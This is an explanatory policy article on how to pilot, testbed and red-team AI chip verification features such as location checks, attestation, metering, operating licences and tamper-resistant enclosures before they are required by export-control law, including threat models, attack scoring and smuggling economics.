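# Pilots, testbeds and red-team programs before AI chip verification features become law

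## What chip verification features are and why people propose testing them first

Chip verification features are functions in an AI chip, or in its firmware, software or enclosure, that let an outside party check claims about the chip's location, identity, state or use. AI chips are the specialised data-centre processors that train and run large AI models. Researchers usually call the features hardware-enabled mechanisms. US bills use the term "chip security mechanism", which also covers on-site audits and periodic attestations by an approved company. Legislators who want these features in every advanced chip have to decide whether to require them before anyone has tried to defeat them at scale.

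Most of the demand for chip verification features comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. But in 2024 neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way to learn who held a chip once it had left the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Regular checks on the chips' rough location could have exposed the move to China. Some researchers want to go further and let states check each other's AI training under a treaty.

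### The main kinds of feature

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist as functional prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms still need engineering work but no basic research. Mechanisms labelled "requires R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and nobody has a clear route to building the "speculative" ones.

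Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. The device generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the verifier in advance. A protected region of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, records information such as which firmware is loaded. The device signs the record with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature proves that the record came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way. Ansari rates attestation as near-term where it builds on functions that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, already ships in its H100 processor. Ansari rates it as requiring R&D where it must hold up against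 a state that has the chip in its own laboratory.

Ping-based location verification uses the same kind of signature together with a clock. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *c* × *t* / 2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The check proves only a maximum distance, but that can be enough to show that a chip is outside China. Internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits in queues, so a verifier may prefer to convert delays into distances using a slower, more realistic speed. This makes the estimate more precise, but an owner with a private fibre line or a satellite link can then make the chip appear closer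 than it is. An owner who copies the private key into a second chip in a permitted location defeats the check altogether. Ansari rates the software version as near-term, citing an estimate of less than $1 million for set-up and several years' upkeep, and puts versions with strong tamper resistance in the R&D tier.

Usage metering tracks how much work a chip does by counting clock cycles, arithmetic operations, memory transfers or energy used. A signed count proves how much computation the chip performed. A regulator could add up the counts from a training run and compare the total with a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The H100 already contains such counters, but they exist for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari places metering in the R&D tier.

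An operating licence is a digital key that unlocks a set amount of work or time, after which the chip slows down or stops until its operator obtains another. The licensor signs each licence to prevent forgery, numbers it to prevent reuse, and writes in a single chip's identity to prevent sharing. If a chip is running at full speed, the licensor approved it recently, unless someone has tampered with the meter or the throttle. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presents a minimal design for a firmware update, which existing chips with certain fairly common security features might be able to support within a year. Two years later, Ansari still places hardware-enforced licensing in the R&D tier. Both may be right, since it is much easier to ship a licence check in firmware than to make one that a determined owner cannot remove.

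A tamper-evident enclosure is a housing that keeps a lasting mark when somebody opens it. An inspector who finds it intact knows that nobody has reached the parts inside, so the feature's value depends on the inspections. More ambitious enclosures wipe the chip's secret keys or blow its fuses when somebody breaks in. Ansari has no separate entry for enclosures, but it does cover a "guarantee processor", a second processor inside a tamper-proof housing that monitors everything passing to and from the AI chip. Ansari rates this as requiring R&D, and the guarantee processor's designers think that high physical security could take several years. A sealed housing also makes it harder to cool AI chips, which need intensive cooling.

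None of the five features reaches the top tier. Most of the measures that do involve record-keeping and observation, such as cloud billing data, electricity monitoring, site inspections and ordinary export controls. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, taking the more conservative view where sources disagreed, and did not attack any hardware. "Near-term" is therefore a judgement about how much engineering remains, and it gives a legislator little evidence of how long a feature would withstand an owner who wanted to fool it.

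The record of commercial chip security gives some reason to worry that verification features could be defeated. Much of chip security was developed to protect users' data from outsiders, but a verification feature has to withstand attacks by the user, who owns the chip and can take it apart. Ansari cites an analysis by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that the H100's existing protections do not cover physical attacks on the processor. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment for ordinary processors, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

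### Four ways to find out

People who want evidence before a mandate (a legal requirement that chips carry or be covered by a verification feature) can use four methods, each suited to a different question.

A pilot is a limited deployment with real users, run to learn how a feature behaves in operation. Of the testing methods, only a pilot exposes the feature to everyday conditions such as congested networks, dead chips that technicians swap out, and data centres that keep their machines off the internet. For a ping-based check, the most useful number from a pilot is probably the false-alarm rate, or how often a chip in a permitted location appears to be somewhere it should not be. O'Gara and colleagues list that rate as an open question, along with whether the check can scale to millions of chips. However, participants in a voluntary pilot have little reason to cheat, so a pilot that runs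 without incident is weak evidence that the feature would catch smugglers.

A testbed is equipment and documentation set up so that builders and outsiders can run repeatable tests on a feature. Engineers can control and repeat conditions more exactly in a testbed than in the field, so they can change one condition at a time, find out which one caused a failure, and run the same attack again after a repair.

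A red team is a group of specialists that a sponsor commissions to try to defeat a feature under agreed conditions and report the results. Because the sponsor knows what access, time and money the team had, even a failed attack shows what a team with those resources did not achieve. Red-teaming can begin before any hardware exists. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes equipment for retrofitting existing data centres, and its designers hope for attacks "on the drawing board" before the system is ready for attacks in the lab.

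A bounty is a published reward for anyone who demonstrates a defined failure. It brings in people and techniques that no sponsor would have thought to seek out. But nobody knows how many people tried, so an unclaimed reward may mean that the feature is strong or that the prize was unattractive.

### The CNAS proposal for a staged rollout

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report, had already proposed introducing the features in steps. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They started from the premise that existing technologies need hardening before anyone relies on them in a setting like export enforcement, and that unfinished versions could still be useful in the meantime.

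Chipmakers would first send exported chips a firmware update containing an early version of an operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. This would be an extra precaution for sales already planned to places with a high risk of diversion (the movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export licence does not allow). Tamper-evident devices would come next, and CNAS thought these could be secure enough wherever inspectors can visit from time to time. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, so that inspections matter less.

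In its summary, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years of technical work to achieve adequate hardware security. Counting from publication in January 2024, they would finish between July 2025 and January 2028. Ansari's ratings of April 2026 suggest that firms did not meet the earlier date, though CNAS was estimating how long the work would take, not whether firms would start it.

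Two government departments would manage the steps. Commerce, which licenses chip exports, would grant licences for different destinations based on a chip's security features. In an example from CNAS's December 2024 working paper, an exporter selling to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates could expect approval for chips with secure location verification and refusal for chips without it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would run red-teaming and bug bounties to find flaws and get them patched. CNAS suggested starting small, with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of chips already on sale.

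The design is attractive because governments would come to depend on a feature gradually, in harder and harder settings, while red teams continue to attack it. It phases in reliance more than installation. CNAS was willing to put an unhardened licence check into the field early, and noted that mandated features need not be used immediately. But the recommendation, as worded, ties export licences to the features a device carries while red-teaming is still under way, so a chip might qualify for an easier licence because it has a location check, whether or not that check has survived an attack. A stricter reading of "test first" would make the licence depend on the test result.

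### Two ways to be wrong

A verification feature can fail even if the law requires it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that features that use the same chip both to run AI workloads and to verify them will likely have irreparable design flaws that let owners get round them, unless there is a major effort to prevent this, possibly including the replacement of millions of insecure chips. This is a prediction, not an experimental finding, but the experience with SGX makes it hard to dismiss. A flaw becomes a policy failure when it allows a class break, a way to defeat a feature that, once found, anyone can repeat cheaply on every unit of the same design. A mandate that puts one design into every exported chip makes such a break more valuable to whoever finds it.

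A failed verification feature would do more damage than wasting engineering work. O'Gara and colleagues hope that reliable verification could spare some countries from stricter export controls. If a government allowed chip exports on that basis and the feature then failed, the chips would already be abroad. Ansari adds that a false sense of security can delay work on more robust safeguards. Flawed features can also harm honest users. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for government officials, which had severe privacy and security vulnerabilities. The same working paper warns that rushing features out without prior research and testing may force acute trade-offs between security and usability.

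The opposite mistake is to wait while chips without the feature accumulate. Manufacturers are producing them in growing numbers, and O'Gara and colleagues argue that the more of them there are, the more of the world's computing power will be hard to govern. These chips also stay in use after better ones arrive. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points to a transition in which older chips run for years with limited guarantees or none. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of AI chips in use doubled every year. Each year of delay would double the number of chips lacking the feature. If every chip made after the delay had it, the old ones would still make up half of the total after one year and a quarter after two.

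Staging allows some of this accumulation in order to lower the risk of a bad mandate, and how worthwhile that is depends on the feature. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A year of hostile testing is a tolerable addition to those five and a half to eight years, particularly if much of it overlaps with development. Development is also the only time when flaws in the circuit are cheap to fix, because after tape-out, when the design goes to manufacture, changing the circuit requires a new production run.

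An early mistake does less harm with a software ping check, since developers can patch the software if someone breaks it, and the check can run on some chips already in use, which makes delay more harmful. But the check still depends on the hardware, and if owners can read the private key out of the chip, no update to the protocol will make its replies trustworthy. Legislative deadlines may not reflect these differences. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a version of the US Chip Security Act under which the government could have mandated anti-tamper features within two years, half the time that CNAS allowed for the slow case.

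## Stating the claim, the attacker and the pass mark

No test can refute the statement "this chip is secure". If a laboratory extracts the chip's private key, the chipmaker can reply that smugglers do not have laboratories. A refutable claim about a location check would be, for example, that if a chip moves more than 500 km, the verifier flags it within 30 days of the move unless the attacker spends more than X dollars per chip. A team would refute this claim by moving a chip 600 km, spending less than X, and going 30 days without an alarm.

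Such a claim must specify several things that the word "secure" leaves open, including a distance that suits the measurement method. Because a ping gives only a maximum distance, a chip can move 500 km and stay inside the same circle. To confine a chip to a 500 km radius, a nearby server must receive its reply within about 3.3 milliseconds. Where servers are sparse, drafters could instead ask whether the check can still rule out that the chip is in China.

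They must also define what counts as an alarm. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location if its replies are too slow to rule that out. If a missing reply counts the same way, a smuggler cannot evade the check by unplugging the chip and has to fake its replies. But honest owners unplug chips too, so the claim needs a limit on false alarms, say one a year per thousand chips. Without that limit, a verifier that flagged every chip every month would pass.

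Testers can measure ordinary reliability by sampling. If they openly move 100 chips and the verifier flags them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of such moves. This reasoning fails against attackers because they do not pick a method at random. If a red team evades the verifier for $800 a chip, evasion costs at most $800 a chip, but a failed attempt does not establish a minimum cost.

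### What the attacker will spend and risk

A threat model is a written statement of who the attacker is, what access and money they have, and what they want. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery.

In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. An example might be a cloud company that wants to avoid a licensing cost but has a reputation to lose. Ansari expects commercial attackers to target mostly the logic, for example by altering firmware where the start-up checks are weak or by exploiting mistakes in the code that validates licences. Signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks can in principle stop this, and the H100 already has some form of both.

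Covertly adversarial attackers will spend substantial sums but want to avoid getting caught, so tamper-evident housings suit this setting. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that the threat of discovery deters cheating when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. If a scheme would earn $20 million and inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. A test for this setting should therefore cover the inspectors as well as the housing, perhaps by giving them a mix of opened and intact housings and counting their mistakes.

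Openly adversarial attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out, so evidence of tampering, such as a mark on the housing, is worthless against them. The feature needs full tamper-proofing, which means it must resist the attack or destroy its own keys while someone takes the chip apart. But O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" relative to the capabilities and budget of the relevant attackers, so the term means little until someone specifies those attackers.

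Smuggling can move chips from a covert attacker to an open one. The shell company in Malaysia was a covert attacker while inspectors could still visit its data centre. Once the chips are in China, their new owner need not fear American inspectors and can attack them openly. A location check may not need to withstand this, as long as it raises the alarm when a chip leaves and nobody can copy the key first. An operating licence does need to withstand open attack, because its purpose is to make the chip useless to whoever ends up with it. CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department work out the required features by analysing attackers separately for different export contexts, with help from the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

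A threat model also has to cover skill, which does not always match boldness. Ansari sorts attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. The second group can use commercially available tools to infer keys from a chip's power consumption, or to disturb its voltage so that a licence check goes wrong. A state that has signed a treaty may have the best laboratories and still be desperate to avoid detection, while a small reseller in a country with no enforcement may have few skills and no reason to hide.

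### How smart-card laboratories score an attack

Smart-card makers already have a standard way to score attacks. They use the Common Criteria, an international framework in which a laboratory examines a product and a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the EU's version for cards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025).

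The method divides an attack into two phases. Identification means devising the attack and showing that it works, and it ends with a step-by-step script. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another unit, which the method assumes a different attacker will do using the script. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, notes that the general Common Criteria method combines the two phases. The table gives the points for each phase, identification first.

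| Factor | Points (identification / exploitation) |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
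| Access (units needed) | under 10 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | none 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; several bespoke types 7/8 |
| Special test samples | public or unnecessary 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

The special samples are units with some protections switched off or with secrets the tester already knows. The laboratory adds up the scores from both phases, and a higher total means a harder attack. If the total is 15 or less, the product gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers of "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", 25 to 30 "moderate", and 31 or more "high". An attack that is impractical on any factor automatically counts as high. These scores come from the February 2025 text of version 2. The agency's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential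 to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final version 2 dated 16 December 2025 as the one that applies. The GlobalPlatform slides of May 2026 give the same bands.

A hypothetical team wants the private key an AI chip uses to sign its location replies. It fires electromagnetic pulses at the chip during start-up until a security check fails, then reads out the key. Working out the attack, or identification, requires more than a month (5 points), an expert (5), chipmaker documents shared only under a non-disclosure agreement (2), fewer than ten chips (0) and specialised equipment costing between €10,000 and €200,000 (3), for a subtotal of 15. With a script of the attack, a proficient technician (2) can repeat it in less than a day (3) with no further inside knowledge (0), fewer than ten chips (0) and the same class of equipment (4), for a subtotal of 9. The total is 24, at the top of the enhanced-basic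 band.

If the chipmaker had instead put the same master key in every chip, one successful attack would compromise them all. ENISA generally awards no points for exploitation in such cases, so the total would fall to 15 and the product would get no rating, even though the team did the same laboratory work.

That is the difference between a single-unit break, which the attacker has to repeat in full on every chip, and a class break. Giving each chip its own key helps, but it does not rule out a class break. If a design flaw lets anyone with the script extract each chip's key in five minutes, separate keys hardly slow a smuggler down. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs so that one break affects only a fraction of chips. They also note that upgrade cycles of around two years force attackers to start again, assuming that each generation fixes the flaws of the last.

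### Where the card method fits AI chips badly

Smart cards use little power, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts, run at gigahertz speeds and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. O'Gara and colleagues found that nobody had extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on such chips. A card laboratory bases its estimate that an attack takes "under a month" on experience with other cards, but no laboratory has comparable experience with AI chips. ENISA expects testing a new card chip at the strictest level of vulnerability analysis to take about three person-months, which may be far too little for an AI processor.

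The prices are also wrong for AI chips. Cards are cheap, so an attack that needs nine of them scores no points for them. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, put the US price of a server with eight B300 chips at about $550,000, or $69,000 per chip. Nine chips would cost about $620,000 and still score zero. Any tool costing more than €200,000 counts as bespoke, the top price bracket, yet a company that deals in these servers could buy a tool just above that threshold for less than the price of one server.

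The scale also has no factor for whether an attack leaves traces. An attack that breaks the housing apart can score the same as one that an inspector would never notice, so the total doesn't measure deterrence in a covert setting. The scale doesn't suit attacks that leave the chip alone either. An attacker might corrupt a verification server's clock, flood the server with traffic, or collude with an internet provider to distort the delays. A separate test of the whole location system would have to cover those attacks.

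One of ENISA's rules for cards also works well for AI chips. If a card system cancels a lost card's key within days, an attack that needs a week to extract the key is not practical. Similarly, if the verifier stops trusting any chip that has been out of contact for 30 days, a smuggler gains nothing from a key extraction that keeps the chip offline for six weeks.

A single total is still a poor guide for export policy because it combines the effort of developing an attack with the effort of repeating it. Smugglers pay to develop an attack only once, but they pay to repeat it on every chip, so testers should report the two costs separately, in dollars.

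### How many chips make a break worthwhile

Let F be the fixed cost of developing a break, c the cost of applying it to each chip, and v the gain from each diverted chip. An attacker who diverts N chips makes a profit of N(v − c) − F. If v is greater than c, the attack is profitable once N exceeds F/(v − c).

With illustrative figures of F = $5 million, c = $500 and v = $10,000, the threshold is 5,000,000/9,500, or about 526 chips. For an order the size of the Malaysian shell company's 2,400, the break would cost an average of $5 million/2,400 + $500, or about $2,600 per chip, and the scheme would make a profit of $17.8 million. That average is the figure to compare with X in the original claim. Because it falls as the number of chips rises, a claim about cost per chip should include the number of chips assumed.

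Actual smuggling premiums were close to the illustrative $10,000 in mid-2025 and have since risen far above it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, reported that sellers in China could make more than $100,000 on a rack of eight B200 chips. By April 2026, a server with eight B300s, a newer model, cost about $1 million there, according to The Standard. A later Financial Times price comes from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The December price, originally from the South China Morning Post, comes from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). The last two columns are calculated with F still at $5 million and c at $500.

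| Date | Price in China (eight chips) | US price | Gap per chip | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200) | $420,000–490,000 | about a third lower | over $12,500 | under 417 chips |
| April 2026 (B300) | about $1 million | about $550,000 | about $56,000 | about 90 chips |
| June 2026 (B300) | over $1.1 million | about $400,000 | about $87,500 | about 57 chips |
| December 2026 (B300) | about $3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | $225,000–279,000 | 18–22 chips |

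Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports that a Washington Post correspondent heard even higher quotes, $3 million to $3.4 million, in the Shenzhen electronics market. These are mostly sellers' asking prices, and the reports disagree about US prices. The gap also has to cover freight, middlemen and the risk of arrest, so a smuggler's v is smaller than the gap. But even if only a tenth of the December gap were profit, v would be at least $22,500, more than twice the illustrative figure.

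At the full December gap, three servers would repay a $5 million break. To deter a 2,400-chip operation through development cost alone, F would have to exceed about $539 million, and hardly any feature could be relied on to cost that much to break. Most of the deterrence therefore has to come from the cost per chip and the penalty for getting caught.

Enforcement can also raise the reward for defeating it, as the price series shows. The Standard's sources blamed the April price rise partly on a crackdown on smuggling, and Freedom Bunker describes further shortages after a Commerce Department rule of 16 November. A location check that caught most smugglers would probably raise prices again, making it more valuable for the remaining smugglers to defeat the check.

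### Fixing the pass mark before the test

The pass mark is the result a feature must achieve. The sponsor should publish it before the attacks begin, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to interpret the result in their own favor. Suppose a team extracts a key in five weeks with $300,000 of equipment. The chipmaker will say the attack is impractical outside a laboratory, opponents of the law will say the feature is broken, and officials facing a statutory deadline will be tempted to side with the chipmaker. If the sponsor has already specified that extraction must cost more than $50,000 per chip across an operation of 1,000 chips, the only remaining dispute is what the attack would cost at that scale.

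Disputes over measurement will still arise. In the card scheme, the developer can challenge the laboratory's score, and the certification body decides if the two cannot agree. But the bands are already published, so nobody can move the boundary between "moderate" and "high" to help a product pass. A chip programme could use the same arrangement, which would also produce the kind of estimate of circumvention costs that the US Chip Security Act calls for.

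A fixed dollar threshold can quickly become outdated, since the premium per chip can rise roughly eighteenfold in 17 months. A sponsor could instead fix a rule, for example that the average cost of evasion must exceed the latest quarterly price gap between China and the United States, and calculate the dollar figure on the day testing begins. The result should also have an expiry date. Under the card method, the effort of inventing a new type of attack stops counting toward the score after a date that the certifiers set, so the same attack on the same chip can score lower later. The tools are also getting cheaper, including the electron microscopes that image a circuit and the ion beams that alter it.

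### Can a feature pass against a state?

A fair objection is that no test can show that a feature would withstand an attack by a state. State laboratories can strip a chip's packaging, probe its wires and edit its circuits, and researchers with far smaller budgets have already published attacks on confidential computing, the technology behind much of today's attestation. If a commissioned team fails to break a chip, that does not show that an intelligence agency with more money and time would also fail.

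Ansari replies that resistance need not be absolute. Evasion has to cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, while an attack by a state has to leave evidence that inspections, chip analysis or inconsistent registry entries could reveal. Ansari's model is nuclear inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies more on detecting cheating than on making it impossible. This answer works well for a treaty between states that admit inspectors, but poorly for smuggled chips in China, where nobody will look for the evidence.

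For those chips, Ansari's more important argument is that physical attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state. The December prices cast doubt on the economics. Paying a laboratory $50,000 to extract each key would have lost money when the premium was $12,500, but could be profitable at $225,000. Throughput may limit attackers more than cost does. A laboratory that handled one chip a day would need more than six years for the shell company's 2,400. Red teams can measure throughput on a handful of chips by recording the hours per chip and the share that survive, and a pass mark for state attackers could set a maximum number of chips per month.

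That pass mark would not cover sabotage in the supply chain, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. A back door inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing can spread through an entire production run without anyone tampering with individual chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes these back doors harder to find. A team that attacks finished chips from the outside could easily miss one, so the claim should explicitly exclude supply-chain sabotage and leave it to controls on design and manufacture.

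## Building prototypes and a testbed that outsiders can use

A red team can test only the parts of a design that the prototype includes. If the team cannot fool a licence check on a development board, for example, that is poor evidence that the finished chip would resist a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply that makes a processor skip a step.

Prototypes come in six levels, from software on existing chips to a new production chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates the effort for most of them. The figure for software is one Ansari cites for location checks.

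| Prototype | What it can show | What it cannot show | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on existing chips | Delays and error rates on real hardware | That an owner will keep running the software | Under $1 million, with several years' upkeep |
| New firmware | Whether start-up checks keep the feature in place | What the proprietary circuits underneath do | 2–4 years to deployment if integration is easy |
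| Development board or programmable chip | Whether the logic gives correct answers | Resistance to physical attack | About 24 person-years for software that logs workloads |
| Enclosure around an existing server | Heat, repairs and traces of tampering | Whether the electronics inside report honestly | 2–10 person-years, ready in 1–3 years |
| Test chip | How a new circuit responds to glitches and probes | How it behaves inside a full-size AI chip | 10–40 person-years of design |
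| Production chip | How the complete feature behaves at full speed and heat | Future generations' security | 1–4 years to reach all leading designs |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full development programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its four projects would take roughly 42 to 92 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining their results. The low ends of both ranges work out to about $240,000 per person-year for salaries, equipment and manufacture. IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million that would end with a mature prototype and leave production to industry.

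### Software on chips already in use

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* identifies ping-based checks as the most promising way to verify a chip's location, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. But an owner could still defeat the check by copying the chip's private key into a decoy.

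*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying individual GPUs (the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) by the small differences that manufacturing leaves between them, even within one model. Before a sale, the verifier would run a short program on each GPU and store the results. The program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms the fingerprint. For each later check, the verifier would send a new number that changes the race, so the owner could not replay an old answer.

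Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for a total of 480 runs. When they compared one new run with the registered ones, they identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two new runs, they were right every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

The method is working software that needs no new equipment, but each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, would gain 29 milliseconds. In that time, a signal could travel to a chip 4,300 km further away and back. The owner could leave a relay in Malaysia and forward the challenges to a chip in China. For now, the method is better evidence of which chip answered than of where it is. Tee and Happel recognise this risk and expect that proving the method secure would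 take several rounds of red-teaming.

They also want tests on more chips, at different temperatures and after transport. Twenty-four GPUs form 276 pairs, while the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would form nearly 2.9 million. A smuggler could search those pairs for the two chips that look most alike.

Other experiments support parts of the idea. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two L40 GPUs by how long each processing unit takes to reach the chip's cache memory. The averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across the units differed enough for a classifier to tell the two GPUs apart every time. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that a similar fingerprint stayed stable under heavy load, which partly addresses the worry about operating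 conditions. But that experiment compared two different products, so it doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. The fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), which uses tiny numerical deviations in a GPU's arithmetic, identifies only the model, so a smuggler could defeat it by leaving behind any chip of the same model.

Software can also keep records of AI training. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been developing systems that extend attestation to the code and data a developer loads. Petrie and Aarne note that these records can support a claim about past work but cannot stop an owner from running other software without the checks.

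### Firmware that only the chipmaker can sign

Owners have less freedom with firmware, because a chip with secure boot (a start-up check on the firmware's signature) loads only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Independent researchers therefore cannot load their own prototype onto a commercial GPU without the manufacturer's help.

With that help, testers could check whether a licence really restricts what a chip can do. Petrie and Aarne suggest making each renewal depend on evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. Testers could then try the most common physical attack on secure boot, which is to replace the firmware and glitch the voltage just as the chip checks the signature. If the attack worked, rewriting the licence code would not help much, and a lasting fix would probably require hardware changes.

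### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor in its sealed housing is part of a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which does not rely on the AI chip's own reports. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component called an interlock, where the guarantee processor can read it. Petrie and Aarne suggest building the interlock into the network card, since other firms can already replace that part.

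If interlocks have to count the operations behind a trained model, each keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and passes the list along with the data. This prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends the work back. If each interlock kept only a running total, the first would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The list shows that 2,000 of the incoming operations were already counted, so the total stays at 3,000. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips normally exchange.

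Most of this has been designed but not yet built. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* expressed hope that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use. These measurements are hard to fake without physical changes and can help identify the type of work the chip is doing, but the prototype doesn't test the interlock or the enclosure. In April 2026, Ansari still cited an assessment that on-chip mechanisms lacked functional prototypes.

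The next step could be a programmable network card or an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne would use one to develop the logging system and leave its security until later. Tests on such a board could also replace some estimates with measurements. They calculate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory about 11%. They guess that developers would tolerate a 5% rise in cost to satisfy regulations. On those figures, encrypting the links might be acceptable but encrypting memory traffic would not, though dedicated encryption circuits could change that.

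A prototype enclosure must let heat out without leaving a hole for an attacker's probe, and a single B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne suggest either passing air through metallised foam, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop and exchanging heat at the enclosure wall.

Larger enclosures are easier to fit, but they would have to be opened more often for repairs because they hold more GPUs. If each GPU had a 2% chance of needing repair in a year, an eight-GPU server would have a 15% chance of needing at least one repair, and a 72-GPU rack a 77% chance. Engineers could include spare GPUs and leave failed ones in place, or inspectors could supervise repairs. A prototype in a working data centre would show which is less disruptive.

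Makers of cryptographic equipment have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest physical rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment, and found no public breaks of any of them. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they found it hard to estimate the extra cost per device. A prototype enclosure would let testers measure that cost, which sponsors need to set a pass mark.

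### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a different defence, in which thousands of small security blocks sit among the circuits that do the chip's work. Each block has no usage allowance when the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to a licensor, and it adds to its allowance when it receives a correctly signed licence. Every operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero the block stops doing its part of the chip's work. The blocks store only the licensor's public key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it.

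Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. These are design calculations for a future chip, not measurements from a working one.

To unlock a chip by physical attack, the owner would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. This would make physical attacks much more laborious, but it would not help against a flaw in the logic that all the blocks share, so Petrie proposes mixing several block designs. Testers could look for logical flaws on an FPGA, long before manufacture. They could use a test chip to measure how often a glitch disables one block and to check whether it can disable many at once.

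Testers should also use the test chip to measure how often blocks fail by accident. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, and one failure were enough to disable the chip, about 1% of honest owners' chips would be disabled every year.

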